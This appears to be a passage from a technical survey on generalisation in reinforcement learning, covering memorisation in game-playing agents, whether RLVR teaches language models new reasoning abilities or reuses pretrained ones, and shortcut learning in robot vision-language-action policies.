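In the examples so far, a general policy could earn as much reward in training as one that memorises, but sometimes it earns less. Bertrán, Martínez and colleagues argue in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that reusing the same training levels encourages what they call speed-running. An agent that has seen a maze before can go straight to the exit, while an agent with a general method has to spend time looking for it. Training then favours the agent that knows the maze, even though the general method would do better in a new one.

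*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that the same conflict can arise when the screen contains everything the agent needs. In the paper's example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better in new zoos by looking through the windows.

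The map shows exactly where the otters are, but the robot can't be sure that it is reading a new map correctly. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as a hidden fact about the world. Several possible environments M are consistent with the training data D, and the agent doesn't know which one is real. The best policy for new levels maximises its average return over all of them,

J(π) = E[J_M(π)], with M drawn from P(M | D),

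where J_M(π) is the return of policy π in environment M. In training there is no such uncertainty, so ordinary algorithms never learn to allow for it.

In one experiment, an agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses what it is. Each wrong guess costs one point, and the agent then guesses again about the same picture. The researchers trained a DQN on a limited set of pictures. When it got a new picture wrong, it repeated the same wrong answer at every step. Suppose such an agent is right about 90% of new pictures and an episode ends after 20 guesses. It would lose an average of 2 points per picture. If it switched to its second choice after a mistake and that choice was always right, it would lose an average of only 0.1.

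Ghosh and colleagues compared the DQN with two modified versions. After a mistake, one guessed at random and the other tried its remaining answers in order. All three versions performed equally well in training, but both modified versions did better on new pictures. All three used the same trained network for their first guess, so the features it had learned did not cause the difference in test scores. An agent can therefore score poorly on new levels because it cannot recover from mistakes, and researchers should look at how it fails before they blame its features.

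### Interpolation between stored cases

An agent that does as well on new levels as on its training levels may still have stored so many cases that every new situation resembles one of them. Imagine a policy that keeps a list of every training position with the correct action, and in a new position copies the action from the most similar one on the list. It passes on new levels only once the list is long enough, because new levels from the same generator then seldom contain anything far from a stored case.

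Whether interpolating between stored cases is worse than following a general rule depends on which cases the policy treats as similar. In the corridor, if the policy treats two positions as similar when the coin is on the same side of the agent, it needs only two stored cases, one for each side, to behave exactly like the rule "go to the coin". If it treats positions as similar when most of their pixels match, a change of wallpaper could make it copy its action from a position where the coin was on the other side. A policy that interpolates can therefore still have good features, since the features determine which cases it treats as similar.

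Testing the policy on both small visual changes that call for a different action and large ones that don't is therefore better than testing it on more new levels. A policy that matches appearances will do badly on both. It also helps to check whether errors become more common as new images become less like any training image, even when the game is no harder. They should if the agent is interpolating between images.

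Another test is to reverse some of the rewards, which shows roughly how much a network can store. Zhang and colleagues' convolutional network scored only 1.2 on 10,000 mazes with half the rewards reversed, but the full 2.1 on 10,000 ordinary mazes, so it probably didn't memorise each ordinary maze separately. The regularity it found may still not be the intended one, since an agent that always runs to the wall also has little to store.

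Song and colleagues found that networks differ greatly in how many levels they can memorise. They replaced the whole observation with the part that differs from level to level, so that an agent could succeed only by memorising. In one such task, the DQN network could memorise 30 levels but not 50, and the IMPALA network could memorise two but not five. A larger IMPALA network, which generalises best of the three on CoinRun, could not memorise even two. A researcher who uses this argument has to measure the limit for the network in question, and can't infer it from the number of weights.

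### Rules with exceptions

A network can also learn a general rule and memorise exceptions to it. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes with 20% of the rewards reversed probably did this. They scored 2.0 on the training mazes. An agent that followed only the ordinary rule would have collected many reversed objects and scored much less, so these agents must have memorised a good deal. They also scored 1.1 on new mazes, where memorised exceptions were no use. When half the rewards were reversed and there was no rule to learn, the corresponding score on new mazes was −0.1.

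To separate the general rule from the memorised exceptions, a researcher could move a distant wall in a training maze. This might stop the network recognising the maze, but it leaves the value of every object unchanged. If the exceptions depend on recognising the maze, the agent should misjudge the reversed objects but still handle the ordinary ones correctly. The researcher would have to score the two kinds of object separately, because the average score would hardly change in a game with only a few exceptions.

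### Regularities of the generator

If a shortcut works on every level a generator can produce, such as running to the far wall in CoinRun, the tester can expose it only with levels from outside the generator's range. *Control of Memory, Active Perception, and Action in Minecraft* (2016) goes outside the training range in maze size. It uses 1,000 random mazes for training and two sets of 1,000 unseen mazes for testing, one with the same sizes as in training and one with larger mazes. An agent that passes the first test and fails the second has learned something that works on new layouts but depends on their size.

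An agent that fails on larger levels may still have learned a general method. The Sokoban network, for example, could solve larger zigzag levels once researchers strengthened its fading signal, which would not have helped a lookup table. Testing on larger levels showed where the network failed, but researchers had to examine its weights to find out why.

### Whether "understanding" adds anything

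One could list the changes under which a policy still performs well, such as new levels, different colours or a moved coin, instead of saying that it "understands" the game. Anyone can check such a list, and it includes only what the network has been shown to do. Most disputes about whether an agent "really" understands its game would be clearer if both sides started with such a list.

A list of the changes an agent can handle covers only those that someone has tried, and people usually want to know about the others. Suppose two agents still succeed after each of the same 50 changes. One has stored cases close to all 50, and the other computes where the coin is and walks to it. We should expect different results from the fifty-first change. If we say that the second agent understands where the coin is, we are predicting how it will handle changes nobody has tested, and the evidence for that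 prediction comes from how the network works. Where researchers know that mechanism, describing it is more useful than saying that the agent understands.

Coping with a change is also somewhat different from what people mean by understanding. Zhang and colleagues mention a bicycle whose front wheel turns left when the rider turns the handlebars right. Learning to ride it can take months, even though the rider knows from the start exactly what has changed. People also memorise routines that a small change can ruin, but the rider can notice that the routine has failed and start working on another.

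The DQN that repeated its wrong guess couldn't do the first part of this, while the version that worked down its list of answers could, in a very limited way. A tester can also test for this ability by making an agent's first attempt fail, for example by blocking the route it always takes, and seeing whether it tries something else.

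## Whether reinforcement learning builds features or reuses pretrained ones

Nearly all the networks in the earlier sections started from random weights, so their features came from training on the game and from their architecture. Many current policies start instead from a network pretrained on huge amounts of text or images. If such a policy contains a useful feature, the network may have learned it during pretraining, and reinforcement learning may only have made the network use it more often.

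### A language model as a policy network

A language model reads text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It is therefore a policy network whose observation is the text so far and whose actions are tokens. Its probability of writing the answer y = (y₁, y₂, …) to a problem x is

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's final answer by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running code against tests. It gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and training makes the token sequences that earned the reward more likely. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, it doesn't show how the model got there, just as collecting the coin doesn't show whether an agent detects coins.

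The model can earn reward only for answers it produces. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and makes eight attempts during training, the chance of any reward is about 0.8%. Most of the reward therefore comes from problems the model can already solve some of the time, which is a reason to expect reinforcement learning to reuse pretrained features.

### Whether the base model could already solve the problems

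Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models after RLVR with the same models before it, called base models. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A model that usually fails may therefore be able to solve the problem when given more attempts.

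Averages over several problems can move in opposite directions. In this invented example, training makes one problem easy for the model and the other impossible:

| Model | Success per attempt, problem 1 | Success per attempt, problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 10% | 88% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more problems than the trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The researchers concluded that RLVR makes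 existing solutions more likely and does not add fundamentally new ones.

A model can reach a correct number by bad reasoning, and this is more likely to happen at least once over many attempts. The researchers therefore read the answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the programming results, because code has to pass every test.

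By contrast, a base model trained to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, improved at every k. So pass@k can detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve.

Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, and found them typical of the base model's own output. However, they ran this test on only two problems.

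Even if RLVR adds no features, it could produce solutions that the base model would practically never find. If a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it completes the solution about once in a million attempts, so its pass@256 is about 0.02%. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the solution 36% of the time. Measured by pass@k, this is a new ability, although the base model could already do each step. A rise in pass@k therefore doesn't prove that training added features, and the dispute about abilities is only partly about features.

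### Problems gained and problems lost

The best-known opposing claim is that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the reasoning boundaries of language models, as the title of *ProRL* (2025) puts it. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to explain why the two sides get different results. They attribute ProRL's gains mainly to longer training on unfamiliar tasks, where the base model does badly.

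They sorted mathematics problems by how often a 3-billion-parameter model solved them, then trained separate copies of it on the easy problems, the hard problems and the full set. The table gives pass@128, in percent, on three sets of test problems after 512 training steps.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
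| Full set | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on easy problems narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, while training on hard ones roughly preserved it. The improvements in the last row are too small to prove much. On MATH-500, the gain is about one problem out of 500.

In a longer run of 2,048 steps on the hard problems, overall pass@128 fell, but pass@128 on problems the starting model had never solved rose steadily. The model was forgetting easy problems while it learned some hard ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this forgetting hides the gains on familiar mathematics, and that the model has little to forget on unfamiliar tasks.

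*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports much the same after following individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but the model also lost the ability to solve a growing number of others, which offset these gains. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting which problems the base model could solve and the trained model could not, as well as the final score.

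Counting gains this way needs a control, because a problem that looks impossible for the base model may only be very hard. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. With another 256 attempts and no training, the same model will solve about 23% of such problems. Only gains beyond those from a second run of the base model are evidence that training helped.

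As of late 2026, few researchers now doubt that much of the improvement in pass@1 comes from raising the probability of solutions the model could already produce. They still disagree about how many new problems a model can learn to solve, on what kinds of task, and after how much training. The experiments described here used open models with at most 32 billion weights, so they may not settle the question for larger models trained for much longer.

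### Gains from random rewards and leaked problems

Benchmark scores can rise even when the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises the best-known case, from a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so information about which answers were right added only 7.7 points.

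Random rewards should push each kind of answer up about as often as down. One explanation for the gain is that clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how much one update can change a token's probability, may stop the pushes from cancelling and so favour what the model already tends to do. This model tends to reason in a style resembling code, which works well on these problems. Others reply that clipping has too small an effect to matter.

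Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. They then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, which can't have appeared in any training text. On these problems, the model improved steadily with correct rewards but not with random or wrong ones. The gains with correct rewards went beyond the base model's limits, which is some evidence that RLVR can teach new abilities.

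*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that the datasets used in its experiments are not among the listed training sources of Qwen2.5-Math. This addresses leaks in the reinforcement learning data, but the suspicion about MATH-500 is that the test problems leaked.

Leaked answers can't explain everything, though. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of the open model OLMo-2 on prompts that told it to solve a mathematics problem and put the answer on a marked line, but gave random tokens instead of a problem. Coin tosses decided the rewards. The model's accuracy on real problems it had not trained on rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. This result depended on keeping the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, so it isn't limited to one family of models.

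This training contained neither mathematics nor information about correct answers, so it can't have taught the model to calculate. The model must already have had the ability, and the training presumably made the model use it, perhaps partly by getting it to reason in steps and write its answers in the expected form. To test whether reward taught a language model something, researchers should therefore train another copy with random rewards and count only the improvement beyond that copy's.

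### Comparing the network before and after training

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), by Mukherjee and colleagues, reports that reinforcement learning changes only 5% to 30% of a model's weights and leaves the rest effectively unchanged. These low percentages are not strong evidence for reuse, because 5% of a model with 7 billion weights is 350 million, far more than any of the game-playing networks in the earlier sections needed for all their features. The changes also span almost every part of the network. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that so few weights change because the model trains on text it wrote itself, which is already close to what it would produce.

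The number of changed weights also doesn't reliably distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce written solutions. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, one supervised model kept 69.5% of its weights unchanged, while two models trained by reinforcement learning kept 45.5% and 53.8%.

Nguyen and colleagues' own test is more revealing. If θ₀ stands for the weights before training and θ for those after it, one can estimate the trained network's output from the old network alone:

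f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The slope ∇f(θ₀) measures how much the old network's output changes when each weight changes slightly. If an estimate of the trained network's output from this slope is accurate, training has mostly adjusted the strength of responses the old network already had. The estimate's error, measured by KL divergence (0 when two sets of probabilities match), was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but 12.7 and 17.9 for two supervised models.

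These models came from different projects and were trained on different data, so the type of training may not explain the whole contrast. An average over ordinary text could also miss a new feature that is active only on rare problems. The estimate began to fail during the long training run on hard problems, the same run in which the model learned to solve new ones. This fits the idea that new abilities sometimes require new features, but doesn't prove it.

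Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, made a more controlled comparison. They trained two copies of the same base model on the same data, one by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning. They then used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of several networks with one shared list of features. For each feature, they measured how much of its strength belongs to the trained model:

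share = ‖d_trained‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_trained‖),

where ‖d‖ is the size of the feature's contribution to that model's activations. A share of 0.5 means that the models have the feature equally, and a share of 1 means that only the trained model has it. Most features had a share near 0.5 under both kinds of training. Supervised training quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning made fewer and more gradual changes.

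The researchers also selected a small set of features that were more active in the reinforcement-trained model on questions that it got right and the base model got wrong. Disabling these features made the trained model worse, and amplifying them improved the base model even on tasks that weren't used to select them. This suggests that the base model could already use these features.

It is less clear what these features do. On CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, one of the base models scored 20.1%, about chance, and its reinforcement-trained copy scored 50.5%. A larger base model scored 77.6% without this training. The smaller base model may have known many of the answers but failed to give them in the right form, and the features may have partly fixed that. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) raises a related concern, reporting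 that many supposed reasoning features detect words that often accompany reasoning. Amplifying such a feature makes the model write the word more often, but the feature encodes nothing about the reasoning.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed one feature through training. They planted arithmetic mistakes in the worked solutions of a model with a billion weights and trained linear probes to detect them from its activations. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a case with a mistake above one without, which is 0.5 for guessing. For one kind of mistake, the scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 training checkpoints, and the other kinds were about as stable. Another probe could tell early copies of the model from late ones at the final answer, with an AUROC of 0.93, but not at the reasoning steps.

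The model therefore doesn't seem to have become better at representing these mistakes. But the first copy they examined had already been trained for 200 steps, so they could have missed an earlier change. Accuracy on the first attempt rose by only 3.3 points over the period, so there was little improvement for a new feature to explain. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of three of the 128 problems.

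### Shortcuts in robot policies built on vision-language models

Robot policies can also inherit features from pretraining. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a network trained on images and text, then learns to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policies in the three studies below were trained to imitate recorded demonstrations, without a reward, so their failures are not evidence about reinforcement learning. The tests, however, would work on any policy.

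In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes from many separate datasets. When asked to put a spoon on a towel, all three went for a Coke can instead. The spoon task came from one dataset and the can from another, so the policies appear to have chosen the task from the look of the scene.

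A large collection can encourage this shortcut if its parts don't overlap. Let u be something that matters to the task, such as the object's position, and v something that doesn't, such as the camera angle. Suppose there are two equally large datasets that share no positions and no angles, and that u and v are independent within each. Xing and colleagues show that the normalised mutual information, which is 1 when u and v determine each other and 0 when they are unrelated, equals

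4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of positions and angles within the two datasets, measured in bits. With one position and one angle in each, C = 0 and the result is 1. With four equally common positions and four angles in each, C = 8 and the result falls to ⅓. But the camera angle still reveals which dataset an episode came from, and so which four positions are possible. More variety within each dataset weakens the link between angle and position, and overlap between the datasets can break it.

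More varied training data helps only if it breaks the correlation the policy relies on, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. In a real robot arm experiment consistent with this, researchers fine-tuned π0, a policy already trained on large robot datasets, on two objects, each filmed from its own camera angle. When they swapped the angles, the policy succeeded 20% of the time. After they added demonstrations of a third object filmed from both angles, it succeeded 75% of the time and no longer used the camera angle as a shortcut. In simulation, the number of angles rose from 2 to 10 but each task had its own angle, and success on the swapped combinations fell to zero.

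#### Crossing the instruction with the visual cue

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, October 2026) used a similar design to compare policies trained on the same demonstrations. In training, each of two tasks had its own camera angle. In the test, each policy got the instruction for one task and the camera angle of the other, so a policy that relied on the angle would attempt the task that matched the angle instead of the instructed one. The table gives percentages averaged over three training runs. "Scrubbed" refers to a remedy explained below.

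| Policy | Success, usual angle | Success, swapped angle | Attempts the wrong task, swapped angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolVLA | 62 | 10 | 0 |
| SmolVLA, scrubbed | 74 | 73 | 0 |
| π0 | 70 | 0 | 99 |
| π0, scrubbed | 69 | 48 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 66 | 0 | 100 |
| π0.5, scrubbed | 45 | 28 | 28 |

π0 competently did the wrong task, while the ordinary SmolVLA usually did neither task, which looks more like a breakdown on unfamiliar input. Success rates alone would have made these failures look similar. The pretrained network also mattered. When the researchers replaced SmolVLA's with others, some versions often took the shortcut, and neither the network's size nor its general ability predicted which versions would.

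Blocking the flow of information from the image to the robot's actions showed that the early layers shift the action towards the visual cue. In SmolVLA, later layers use the instruction to shift it back. The remedy, called task scrubbing, trains a classifier to predict the task from the visual features while training the visual part of the network to make that prediction fail. This makes the instruction a more dependable guide than the image. After training, a fresh linear probe could still identify the task from the visual features, even in policies that had stopped acting on the cue, so a probe alone would not have detected the improvement.

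The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because Gerigk and colleagues chose the scrubbing strength partly by how well the policy did on swapped combinations. One of the three scrubbed π0.5 runs still took the shortcut about 90% of the time.

#### Pairing changes that should and should not alter the action

The other test from October 2026, by Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, follows the rule that a good set of tests should include both kinds of change. One edit adds a distracting object out of the robot's way, which should leave the movement as it was. Another names a different object, which should alter the movement by an amount known from demonstrations. Let R be how much the policy reacts to the first kind of edit, and S the share of the required change it makes in response to the second, both limited to between 0 and 1. The score, called GroundFscore, is

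2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R).

A policy that ignores its input (R = 0, S = 0) scores 0, and so does one that reacts fully to everything (R = 1, S = 1). A policy with R = 0.2 and S = 0.6 scores about 0.69.

The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 to put named objects into named containers. A distracting object near the camera on the robot's wrist diverted the policy in 68% of trials. Without that camera, that figure fell to 12%, but the policy also chose the instructed object less often, 48% of the time instead of 88%, and its GroundFscore for visual edits fell from 0.28 to 0.16.

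More demonstrations of the same kind raised the policy's success rate but did little to reduce its reliance on shortcuts. With eight times as many, success rose from 30% to 48%, while the average GroundFscore rose only from 0.21 to 0.25. The researchers' training method adds distracting objects, more detailed instructions and relabelled recordings of failed attempts. With the ordinary number of demonstrations, it raised success from 42% to 84% and the average score from 0.24 to 0.57. Part of the gain in score was to be expected, because the training included distractors like those in the test.

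Across 36 trained policies, GroundFscore predicted better than ordinary success how often the robot would fail in trials designed to expose shortcuts, with rank correlations of 0.72 for GroundFscore and 0.31 for ordinary success. Computing the score requires only predicted movements for pairs of inputs, without any robot trials. Researchers could therefore calculate it for the same policy before and after reinforcement learning to see whether reward had made the policy more or less dependent on shortcuts.
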